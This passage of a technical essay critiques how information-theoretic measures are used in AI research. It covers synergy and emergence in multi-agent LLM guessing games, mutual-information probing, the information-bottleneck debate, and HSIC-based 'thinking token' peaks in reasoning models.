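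Individual power is unaffected by the useless switches only because somebody has listed the goals that count. If the list omits a goal that a person has, an AI system could make that goal unattainable without lowering the person's individual power. Their empowerment would usually fall, because they could reach fewer states.

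## Synergy and emergence in groups of agents

Developers of multi-agent systems often say that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Testing this requires separating the information that the members carry individually from *synergy*, which is information about a target that several variables give jointly and none gives alone. In the research covered here, a group shows emergence if it has synergy about its own future.

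### Splitting information into parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed *partial information decomposition*. It splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either source gives. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source, and S is the synergy. Each source alone gives its unique part plus the redundant part, so I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂. These are three equations with four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one part, usually redundancy, before calculating the others. Synergy is then

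S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + R

If the target is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, neither flip alone is informative about it, so the whole bit is synergy. If the target is instead a copy of both flips, one would expect each flip to contribute one unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy with a function called I_min. For each outcome of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources give about that outcome, then averages over outcomes. A simpler function, *minimum mutual information* (MMI), sets the redundancy R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). When the target is a copy of two independent coin flips, both functions give one bit of redundancy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the flips give the same amount of information but about different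 things. They required that the redundancy about a copy equal the mutual information between the sources, and constructed a function that meets this condition.

I_min and MMI can also disagree with each other. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a program is equally likely to work, to have a faulty parser or to have a faulty database. One agent sees only whether the parser is faulty, and another sees only whether the database is. All values are in bits:

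| Target | Redundancy function | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two flips | I_min or MMI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of two flips | I_min or MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of two flips | Harder and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State of the program | I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| State of the program | MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |

The choice of function doubles the synergy in the program example and determines whether the copy has any. MMI is well justified when all variables are jointly normal and the target is a single number, because *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) proved that a class of decompositions reduces to MMI in that setting. No such result covers the general case. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that some of the conditions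 researchers want a decomposition to meet are incompatible, so no function is best for every purpose.

### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the decomposition to groups of agents that never communicate. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, an agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. It doesn't see the other guesses or know the group's size. On the study's project page, Riedl (2026) illustrates the difficulty using a target of 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if everyone then guesses 6, the total of 60 is too high. Agents with identical strategies will keep alternating between too low and too high, so some have to guess higher than others to reach the target.

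Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. The *persona* prompt also gives each agent a different character, with a name, a job and a personality. The *theory-of-mind* prompt keeps the persona and adds an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so the claim that the prompts led to different kinds of coordination rests on other measures.

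For these measures, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and used the group's total error, V, as the state of the whole. He then coded every variable as high or low, with about half of the rounds in each category. The *practical criterion*, which comes from *Reconciling emergences* (2020), is the score

I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

where Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in round t. It is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the ten individual guesses do when one adds up their separate contributions. *Reconciling emergences* treats a positive score as a sign of "causal emergence", but specifies that with observational data, causality means predictive ability.

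The *emergence capacity* test takes two agents' current guesses as sources and their joint next guesses as the target:

I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ; (Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁, Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)) = R + Uᵢ + Uⱼ + S

The group's value is the median S over all 45 pairs. Riedl used I_min for the main analysis and MMI as a check.

The *coalition test* asks how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them:

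I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − the largest I₂ of any pair in the triplet

Here I₂ is the same quantity for two agents, and the group's values are medians over all 120 triplets.

### Four groups with known behavior

Invented groups of ten agents show what these tests respond to. The values are in bits, with every variable coded as high or low:

| Group | Practical criterion | Pair synergy | I₃ | G₃ |
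|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents alternate between high and low | −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each agent follows the shared feedback 90% of the time, and the group always overshoots | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Agents have no contact and no feedback, and each one's guesses drift slowly | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Guesses are random in every round but always offset each other exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

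The identical agents score −9 because any one of them alone can predict the next error. The group's own error contributes one bit, and the formula subtracts that same bit ten times. A group can therefore have plenty of synergy and still score below zero. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that such scores tend to miss emergence in large systems for this reason. Their simplest correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n members share. For the identical agents that is nine bits, which brings the score to zero. The correction needs a redundancy function, so the result again depends on which one is chosen.

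The agents without contact have positive values on every test. In this example, each agent's successive guesses are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The total drifts as slowly as the guesses do, so its current value predicts its next value well, while a single guess reveals little about the total. The pair synergy arises as it does in the copy. Each agent's guess predicts only its own next guess, but I_min and MMI count the two equal amounts of information as redundant, and the formula for S then adds the same amount of synergy. If the two agents were identical, their synergy would be zero, so cutting the link between agents can raise this measure. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites Varley for the same point about MMI, that synergy can increase when a system disintegrates.

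The agents that offset each other are arguably the best coordinated, yet they score zero on all three tests, because the tests compare one round with the next and these agents compensate for each other within a round.

### What shuffling removes

Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data rather than relying on raw values like these. For the bias-corrected estimates, he subtracted the median of the shuffled values. One type of shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, which keeps every total intact and tests whether it matters which agent made which guess. The other type, which produced the main results, cuts the episode into two-round blocks and reorders them.

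The paper's main text describes the time shuffle as preserving individual dynamics while disrupting the alignment between agents, but its appendix describes reordering time jointly for all agents, which does nearly the opposite. Guesses from the same round stay together, while each agent's sequence breaks up at the end of every block. For the agents without contact, correcting with this joint shuffle would reduce pair synergy from 0.41 to 0.11 bits and the practical criterion from 0.16 to 0.03 bits. Both corrected values would remain clearly positive, although there is no coordination to detect. Shifting each agent's sequence by a different number of rounds would be a better test, because it keeps most of the individual dynamics and breaks the alignment.

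A related problem is that the shared feedback is a common cause of all ten agents' next guesses, and the agents also affect it through their total. In the invented group that follows feedback, no agent considers any other, but I₃, G₃ and pair synergy are all positive. If the feedback alternates strictly, reordering blocks of two rounds preserves the alternation, so the correction removes this dependence. But if the feedback stays the same for several rounds, as when a group approaches the target in small steps, the shuffle breaks up those runs, so the correction does not remove the dependence.

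Riedl addressed such explanations in two further ways. He removed linear time trends from each agent's guesses, and in a separate analysis he subtracted the behavior of simulated agents performing an exact binary search. The simulated agents are a sensible baseline because they respond to feedback without coordinating, but they are deterministic, so they cannot reproduce dependence that arises when agents respond to the same feedback in different or partly random ways. One could test for this dependence by giving agents the same recorded sequence of feedback in separate sessions, where they cannot affect each other, and then assembling them into groups of ten for analysis.

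### A small share of significant groups and a tiny combined p-value

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05. That is 21 of 600, when chance alone would produce about 30. Yet Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of many experiments, gave a result below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and for each prompt separately. Its statistic is

−2 Σ ln p

Fisher's statistic for combining p-values averages 400 across 200 groups with no effect, and it must reach about 680 to give a combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶. This requires the geometric mean of the individual p-values to be at most 0.18, compared with 0.37 if there is no effect.

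A few very strong groups could not produce this result on their own if their p-values were above zero. Riedl used 200 shuffles for most analyses and 1,000 to confirm the emergence tests, so the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.005 or 0.001. Even if all 21 significant groups had that value, nearly all of the other 579 would have to lie between 0.05 and roughly 0.45, assuming an even spread. That distribution would be odd, because a weak effect in every group normally pushes more than 5% of p-values below 0.05, and only 21 of the 600 were that low. Short games might explain part of it, because a six-round game has only three blocks and six possible orders, so its p-value can hardly fall below one in six.

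The other possibility is that some p-values were exactly zero. This happens if no shuffle reaches the observed score and the researcher doesn't count the observed arrangement among the possible ones. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero makes the combined p-value zero. A histogram of the p-values would show which explanation applies. It would also help to know how the analysis treated ties, which are common with short episodes and two-valued variables, and whether simulated groups without coordination produce evenly spread p-values.

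The combined p-value depends little on the share of significant groups. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, 3.3% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, almost the same as with GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1. The other models had combined p-values of 0.015 (Llama 3.1 70B), 0.0002 (Qwen3) and 0.66 (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

Riedl also tested whether the bias-corrected scores tended to be above zero after removing time trends. With GPT-4.1, they did for all three prompts (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain prompt, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for personas and 0.02 for theory of mind). The median corrected score was 0.073 bits. This is better evidence that the real data differ from the shuffled data, but a positive corrected score doesn't mean that the whole exceeded the sum of its parts. The highest corrected score was 4.9, although the raw score cannot exceed one bit when V has two values, so the median shuffled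 score in that group must have been below −3.8. A group can therefore have a positive corrected score merely because its raw score is less negative than its shuffled scores.

### Which prompt had the most synergy

The emergence capacity test was significant in many more groups, 32% overall. It was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl writes on the project page that the theory-of-mind condition produces "strong, sustained emergence capacity", but in the paper's main analysis that condition had the weakest evidence of the three on both this test and the practical criterion.

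The ranking depends on how one prepares the data. These are p-values for pair synergy when Riedl sorted the variables into three bins instead of two:

| Correction | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear time trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Simulated binary search subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the binary-search baseline stricter and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups had complementary structure beyond a shared response to feedback. The argument for the baseline is reasonable, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. The p-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests, and the p-value for all groups together was 0.948.

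Switching to MMI is also a weaker check than it seems. Redundancy has a plus sign in the formula for S, so with the same data, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. Overestimating redundancy therefore raises synergy estimates, whereas the paper argues that MMI makes them more conservative by overestimating redundancy. With MMI and the Miller–Madow correction, 20% of groups had significant results. Since I_min and MMI both assign a full bit of synergy to a copy, their agreement cannot rule out that agents were only predicting their own next guesses.

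The clearest evidence of lasting differences between agents comes from a test that doesn't use information theory. Riedl fitted statistical models to each group's guesses and tested whether the agents' guesses differed consistently in level or in how they changed over time. More groups had such differences with personas than with the plain prompt, and the share was highest with theory of mind. Some difference is expected when each agent has a different prompt, and it isn't enough for a group to succeed. With Llama 3.1 8B, agents differed in 80% to 92% of groups, but only 5.5% to 14% of groups found the target.

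### Synergy and success

Groups that solve the game quickly produce less data, so their synergy estimates differ for reasons unrelated to coordination. Riedl therefore calculated synergy and redundancy from the first ten rounds only. Neither predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both alignment on a common goal and complementary contributions, which matches findings about human teams.

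Ten rounds contain nine transitions, but each pair of agents has 16 possible combinations of current and next guesses. When the guesses are independent, the usual bias formula gives about 0.7 bits of spurious information, out of a maximum of two bits. Corrections can reduce this error but cannot recover much detail from nine observations. The analysis also had to leave out the 23% of groups that finished before round ten, all of which had succeeded. Riedl gave more weight to the remaining groups whose targets made an early finish likely. This adjusts for the difficulty of the target but not for other reasons that groups finished early.

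In a separate analysis, Riedl tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). Riedl calls this marginal in one place and significant in another. He assigned the prompts but not the level of synergy, so the estimate assumes that nothing else affected both early synergy and success. Since the prompt did not significantly change the overall success rate, the result at most justifies a larger experiment.

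### Predictability and stability

In Riedl's experiment, I₃ after correction was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Because the prompts were the experimental treatment, this is good evidence that asking agents to think about others changed how the group's error developed. Riedl also divides I₃ by the entropy of V, calls the result "Total Stability", and draws the stronger conclusion that the prompt moved groups from a chaotic regime into "a deep basin of attraction".

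Because V is split evenly into high and low, its entropy is about one bit, so Total Stability nearly equals I₃. It measures how predictable the next error is. A system is stable, however, if it returns to its state after a disturbance, and a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system reaches the same state. The identical agents that alternate forever have a Total Stability of 1, the highest possible value, even though they fail in the way the game was designed to expose. If a group's total stops changing, V has no entropy and Total Stability is undefined.

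Reordering blocks of two rounds doesn't change a perfectly alternating sequence, so the shuffled value is also 1 and the corrected value is zero. Values near zero with the plain and persona prompts could therefore reflect either chaos or very regular oscillation. A positive corrected value requires a pattern that the shuffle destroys, such as long runs of high errors followed by long runs of low ones. The theory-of-mind prompt might have produced such runs by making agents adjust more gradually.

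Results from the other models give little reason to equate I₃ with successful coordination. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly got stuck oscillating, yet their combined test for I₃ was highly significant. Groups of Qwen3 agents solved 51% to 71% of games, but their combined p-value for I₃ was 1. Qwen3 also needed an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering, because its reasoning otherwise ran in loops. Such an instruction can itself make guesses more persistent.

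One could test for a basin of attraction by replacing several agents' guesses for a round, or giving the group false feedback, and seeing whether it returns to its earlier pattern. A model of the dynamics can also provide evidence. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) derives equations for how large groups of language-model agents settle on one of several conventions. These equations show the basins of the competing outcomes directly, and the paper's simulations converged to their predictions above a critical group size.

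### The argument for information decomposition

Riedl is more careful than most who make claims about teamwork among agents. Riedl tried to refute the study's findings using shuffled data, a simulated baseline, different numbers of bins and several models, and reported results that weakened them. The paper also cautions that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since simple learning rules and contagion processes can produce it. Riedl does not claim to show the direction of causation and acknowledges that a single task is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

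In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued more broadly that claims of emergence in AI should rest on this kind of analysis. Researchers use "synergy" for interactions between parts of a neural network, for the advantage of a team over its members, and for the benefits of human–AI collaboration. Without a common criterion, such claims are hard to compare or dispute. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They want to use the decomposition to clarify what simpler measures capture, not to replace them.

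Positive synergy is useful as a necessary condition for emergence. If every agent in a team has the same information, the decomposition gives zero synergy, however well the team performs. But Riedl and Rosas also treat positive synergy as confirmation of emergence, and the drifting agents without contact would pass that test. They list the 2025 study as having identified causes because it randomized the prompts. Randomization can show that a prompt changed the measured synergy, but not that the measured synergy was coordination.

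Their argument about human–AI teams has a similar gap. People improved with an AI system's help even on questions the system could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas infer that the AI's information about the outcome was close to zero on these questions, so the improvement must have been synergy. However, wrong answers can still carry information about the outcome. If a system always chooses the wrong one of two options, anyone who knows this can work out the right answer.

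The same paper includes reporting guidelines that address many of these problems. Researchers should rule out shared cues and each component's dependence on its own past, treat a negative practical criterion as inconclusive, and check that their software recovers the known parts of simple cases, including the copy and the exclusive-or. They should also repeat the analysis with a second redundancy function that can disagree with the first. For the emergence capacity test, Harder and colleagues' function would qualify because it assigns zero synergy to independent agents whose guesses predict only their own next guesses.

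## Mutual information in the study of model internals

Researchers also compute MI inside a single network, for example between the activations of one layer and the correct answer to a question. They often take a high value as a sign that the network has worked out the answer. MI can't show this, because processing cannot add information about the input. If the activations h are a function of the input x, then for any property y

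I(h;y) ≤ I(x;y)

Suppose y is whether two random bits differ. A network's first layer contains the two bits, and its second layer contains a single unit that is on exactly when they differ. Each layer has one bit of MI with y, so MI doesn't show that the network computed y between them. In the sycophancy example, the user's opinion is part of the prompt, so any layer that retains the prompt has one bit of MI with the cue, even in an agent that ignores the user's opinion. A low MI would be more informative, because it would show that the network had discarded information about the property.

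### Probes and usable information

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang warned that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. They preferred probes that do well on real labels and badly on random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues disagreed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If the aim is to estimate MI, a probe's average loss gives a lower bound,

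I(h;y) ≥ H(y) − loss

and the best available probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. But they also pointed out that a language model's activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself does. If the aim really is to estimate MI, then the answer says very little about what the model has learned.

Xu and colleagues changed the quantity instead, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their *usable information*, or V-information, is

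I_V(h→y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|h)

Here H_V(y|h) is the lowest average loss that any predictor from a chosen family V can reach with access to h, and H_V(y) is the lowest that any can reach without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is Shannon's MI. If V contains only linear classifiers, the layer with two separate bits has no usable information about whether they differ, while the next layer has one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which makes this measure closer than Shannon's MI to what people mean when they say that a network has worked something out.

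The value depends on V, so the researcher has to justify the choice of V. A linear family is often reasonable because the next layer usually starts with a linear operation. Even then, showing that a probe can use the activations doesn't prove that the network does.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used MI to explain how networks learn. They trained small networks on 12-bit inputs, sorted the activations into 30 bins, and tracked each layer's MI with the input and with the correct label. MI with the input fell after an early phase in which the network fitted the labels. They concluded that networks compress their inputs during training and that this compression helps them generalize.

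In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim that deep networks generalize because they compress their inputs during training. They found compression in networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, but generally not in networks with the more common ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. They also found that networks could generalize without compressing.

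Binning can make even a single unit appear to compress its input. Suppose the unit computes tanh(ws), and four equally likely inputs have s = −3, −1, 1 and 3. With w = 0.3, the outputs are about −0.72, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.72, which fall into four bins, so the binned MI is 2 bits. With w = 3, all outputs are within 0.005 of −1 or 1 and fall into only two bins, so the binned MI is 1 bit. The true MI is still 2 bits, because the four outputs are different numbers.

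*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2019) showed that this problem is general. In a deterministic network with such units, the true MI between input and layer is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. The changes in binned MI had instead tracked *clustering*, or how closely the network groups the activations for inputs of the same class. The measurements were useful because clustering is a real and interesting part of training, but they should not have been called MI.

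Adding noise is one way to get a finite and meaningful MI. Hu and Principe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, consider MI potentially ill-posed for deterministic, noise-free networks and assume Gaussian noise to make the dependence measurable. The MI then depends on the amount of noise. A normally distributed activation with a standard deviation of 1 carries 3.3 bits if the noise's standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01. Neural estimators avoid bins but are subject to the instability and the ln N limit on certified lower bounds discussed earlier.

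### Peaks at "Wait" and "Hmm"

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked at which of these steps a model's hidden state is most informative about the correct answer. They studied five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series and QwQ-32B, using 100 randomly chosen competition math problems.

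For every token a model generated, they recorded the hidden state in the last layer. They also fed the reference solution into the same model and recorded its hidden state. They then estimated the "MI" between each generated token's state and the solution's state, which gave a trace with one value per token. A token counted as a peak if its value was above

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the trace fall below. Depending on the model, peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens. The words the models were most likely to produce at these points included "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Wait". Qian and colleagues called them "thinking tokens" and concluded that the hidden states there carry a lot of information about the correct answer.

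This rule finds outliers in almost any data, so the number of peaks is not evidence for special moments. It flags 0.35% of values in a normal distribution and 4.8% in an exponential distribution, which has no separate group of high values. The rates for all six models lie between these two figures. Evidence that the peaks mark special moments therefore has to come from where they occur and what the trace measures.

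### HSIC in place of mutual information

MI is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so Qian and colleagues computed the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) and reported it as MI. HSIC checks whether observations with similar values of X also tend to have similar values of Y. A function called a kernel, k for X and l for Y, scores the similarity of two values:

HSIC(X,Y) = E[k(X,X′) l(Y,Y′)] + E[k(X,X′)] E[l(Y,Y′)] − 2 E[ E_X′[k(X,X′)] E_Y′[l(Y,Y′)] ]

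X′ and Y′ are a second, independent draw of the same pair of variables. Qian and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical values and falls toward zero as their distance grows. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, just like MI. But HSIC is not in bits, and above zero the two quantities can rank the same cases differently.

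The sycophancy example shows this with only four numbers per table. Suppose half of the trials have the cue, and code the presence of the cue and of the behavior as 0 or 1:

| Behavior rates with and without the cue | MI (bits) | HSIC, very small σ | HSIC, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% | 0.066 | 0.0225 | 0.0035 |
| 40% and 10% | 0.091 | 0.0225 | 0.0035 |
| 25% and 0% | 0.138 | 0.0156 | 0.0024 |
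| 30% and 0% | 0.169 | 0.0225 | 0.0035 |

With a very small bandwidth, HSIC is a quarter of the squared difference between the two rates, so three of the pairs have the same HSIC but different MI. The pair with rates of 25% and 0% has the lowest HSIC, but about twice the MI of the first pair. The last column shows that the bandwidth alone can change HSIC more than sixfold. Coding the labels as 0 and 0.01 would also change HSIC, bringing it close to zero with σ = 1, but would not change MI.

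*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses such a change of scale to prove that MI is not a monotonic function of HSIC. The proof starts with two pairs of dependent variables that differ in MI. Multiplying one variable in a pair by a positive number doesn't change the MI, because the scaling is reversible. But as that number approaches zero, all values of the variable become similar under the kernel, and HSIC falls continuously to zero. Shrinking one variable in each pair can therefore give both pairs the same HSIC while their MI still differs. So no formula can convert HSIC into MI for all distributions, and a rise in HSIC does not imply a rise in MI.

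Simai and colleagues still use HSIC to remove a concept, such as gender, from a language model's representations. This use is appropriate because their penalty on HSIC pushes the dependence between representation and concept toward zero, where HSIC and MI agree. To preserve the remaining information, they train a decoder to reconstruct the original representation rather than maximizing HSIC. Peaks are high values, where a researcher can't count on HSIC and MI to agree.

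### Values that the formula cannot produce

From n samples, Qian and colleagues compute

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables of the kernel values for all pairs of samples, H subtracts the row and column averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. All kernel values lie between 0 and 1, and numbers in that range have a variance of at most 1/4. The squares of the n² entries in each centered table therefore add up to at most n²/4, and so the trace cannot exceed n²/4 either. The largest possible HSIC is

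n² / 4(n − 1)²

This is 1 for two samples and close to 0.25 for large samples. But these are the averages that Qian and colleagues report for the five reasoning models and the ordinary models they came from:

| Original model | Average before reasoning training | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.197 | 3.302 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.313 | 3.351 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.767 | 4.035 |
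| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.060 |

Six of the ten averages are above 1, so they cannot come from the printed formula. The NeurIPS version of Qian and colleagues' paper has the same formula and averages, and does not mention rescaling. Their code may have used a normalized variant. They cite earlier work by Ma, Lewis and Kleijn as a model for their implementation, and that work used a version of HSIC that can exceed 1. Values computed that way would still not be MI.

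Qian and colleagues infer from the higher averages after training that reasoning models encode more information about correct reasoning. But by the same logic, the 32B Qwen reasoning model would encode 67 times as much as the 70B Llama one. That gap is more likely to arise because hidden states in the two families differ in scale relative to the bandwidth. Reasoning training could also change the scale, so the increase within each pair is hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues chose the bandwidth by searching between 50 and 400, but don't say what the search optimized.

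### One problem, one trace

MI and HSIC both measure how two variables vary together over many paired observations, but each published trace belongs to a single problem. The reference solution to that problem is fixed, so it has no entropy and its true MI with any variable is zero. With a single pair of hidden states, the HSIC formula gives zero divided by zero.

The samples must therefore be something else, and neither version of the paper states what. The code may treat the coordinates of the two hidden states as samples, so that two vectors with 4,096 coordinates would provide 4,096 pairs of numbers. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) followed the same implementation and describes using a 512-dimensional subsample of the hidden state, which is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it. For one model, Yauw, Kou and Yang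 set the bandwidth from distances between whole hidden states, which is less consistent with it.

If the coordinates are the samples, the trace measures how similar two vectors are. This suggests a simpler explanation for the words at the peaks. The last layer mostly encodes what the model will write next. If the solution's hidden state comes from its final token, the model has just read a complete text and is about to start a new sentence. The most similar states should then come from generated tokens where the model is also about to start a sentence, such as "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Okay".

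Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Qian and colleagues list 15 thinking tokens after removing punctuation and single characters, and all 15 are capitalized. On medical questions, peaks also occurred at "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin", which often start sentences but are hardly signs of reflection. The results for QwQ-32B fit less well, because its frequent peak tokens included lowercase "the" and "we".

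A simple control, recomputing the trace with the solution to a different problem, would help decide between the two explanations. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would not depend on the correct answer to the original problem. Qian and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Error bounds for a different quantity

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems about the probability p that the model's answer is wrong. Let y be the correct answer, and let S be the sum

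S = I(y;h₁) + I(y;h₂|h₁) + … + I(y;h_T|h₁,…,h_T₋₁)

over the hidden states of all T steps. The theorems state that

[H(y) − S − h(p)] / log(M − 1) ≤ p ≤ ½ [H(y) − S]

where M is the number of possible answers and h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Qian and colleagues argue that peaks can increase S and so help the model answer correctly.

The terms in S are conditional, but the trace treats each step separately. If two hidden states contain the same bit about the answer, the trace peaks at one bit for each, but the second peak adds nothing to S. If the answer is the exclusive-or of two bits in different states, the trace is flat at zero for both, even though together they add one bit to S.

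Reasoning also cannot raise S above the information in the question. A math problem normally has one correct answer, so the question determines y. If the first hidden state distinguishes all the questions, the first term already equals H(y), and every later term is zero. In the published version, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that S has an upper limit, however many steps are added. They suggest adding a term for noise that accumulates over long reasoning, but do not replace the trace with an estimate of S.

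Another problem with the upper bound is that its proof takes p to be the error rate of the best possible guess from all the hidden states, while the theorem defines p as the model's error rate. Suppose a model works out the correct answer to every yes-or-no question and then gives the opposite one. Then S equals H(y), so by the theorem the model's error rate should be zero, but it is always wrong. The lower bound doesn't have this problem, because it applies to any way of choosing an answer from the hidden states.

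### Changing the bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues tested whether the peaks also appear in other kinds of problems. They used three of the models that Qian and colleagues had studied, with 200 problems from each of four domains. Because a badly chosen bandwidth makes all hidden states look almost equally similar or dissimilar, they calibrated it for each architecture. They used σ = 50 for the two Qwen models, and for Llama-8B the median distance between the hidden states in each problem. The table shows the share of problems with at least one peak:

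| Model | Math | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0% | 79.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 54.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Llama-8B | 96.5% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Qwen-14B has peaks in every logic problem and Qwen-7B has them in none, which would be odd if peaks marked the moments when a model gains information about the answer. Yauw and colleagues attribute the missing peaks to the kernel, and their test of other bandwidths supports this. The share of logic problems with peaks was 41.5% at σ = 10, zero at 25 and 50, 22% at 100 and 60.5% at 200. The researchers caution that these shares aren't directly comparable between architectures, because the bandwidths differ.

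The bandwidth σ also affected which tokens appeared at the peaks. On math and code, peaks fell mostly on punctuation and spaces when σ was 25 or less, and on words such as "So" and "Let" when it was 100 or more. A researcher who used only a narrow kernel might therefore have associated thinking with punctuation.

The peaks also varied between runs. Yauw and colleagues had each model attempt each math problem three times with random sampling and compared the sets of peak tokens. In problems with peaks, the tokens that were peaks in all three runs made up on average 23% of those that were peaks in any run for Qwen-7B, 28% for Qwen-14B and 9% for Llama-8B. This overlap did not differ significantly in any model between problems that the model solved in all three runs and other problems.

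The most stable peak token in each model was the one that opened its reasoning: "First" for Qwen-7B, "Okay" for Qwen-14B and a line break for Llama-8B. Qwen-7B opened with its token on 192 of the 200 problems, and the other two models opened with theirs on all 200. The hidden state at that token may still differ between problems, but the model has not yet written any reasoning steps.

Yauw and colleagues report one result that would link peaks to the quality of reasoning. They call a problem "genuine" if the model solved it in all three runs and some peak token recurred in all of them, and "lucky" if the model solved it at least once but no peak token recurred. They conclude that genuine problems have fewer and weaker peaks than lucky ones, with effect sizes as large as −0.96 for Qwen-14B.

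Their counts suggest the opposite, at least for the number of peaks. Qwen-14B solved 188 of the 200 math problems in all three runs. Yauw and colleagues labeled 68 of these genuine and 120 lucky. Only 89 of the 188 had any peaks. These included all 68 genuine problems, which had at least one peak in each run, so 99 of the 120 lucky problems had none. The negative sign may therefore reflect how the software orders the two groups. The comparison is also circular, because the peaks were used to define the groups.

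Another of their findings looks like convergent evidence but may not be. They compared the peaks with "deep-thinking" tokens, for which the model's prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of its layers. Depending on the model and domain, 63% to 94% of peaks fell on such tokens. But deep-thinking tokens made up 46% to 76% of all tokens, so much of the overlap would occur by chance. The rest might arise because the start of a sentence is hard to predict, which would make the prediction settle later whether or not the model's state resembled the solution's.

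### Banning the words

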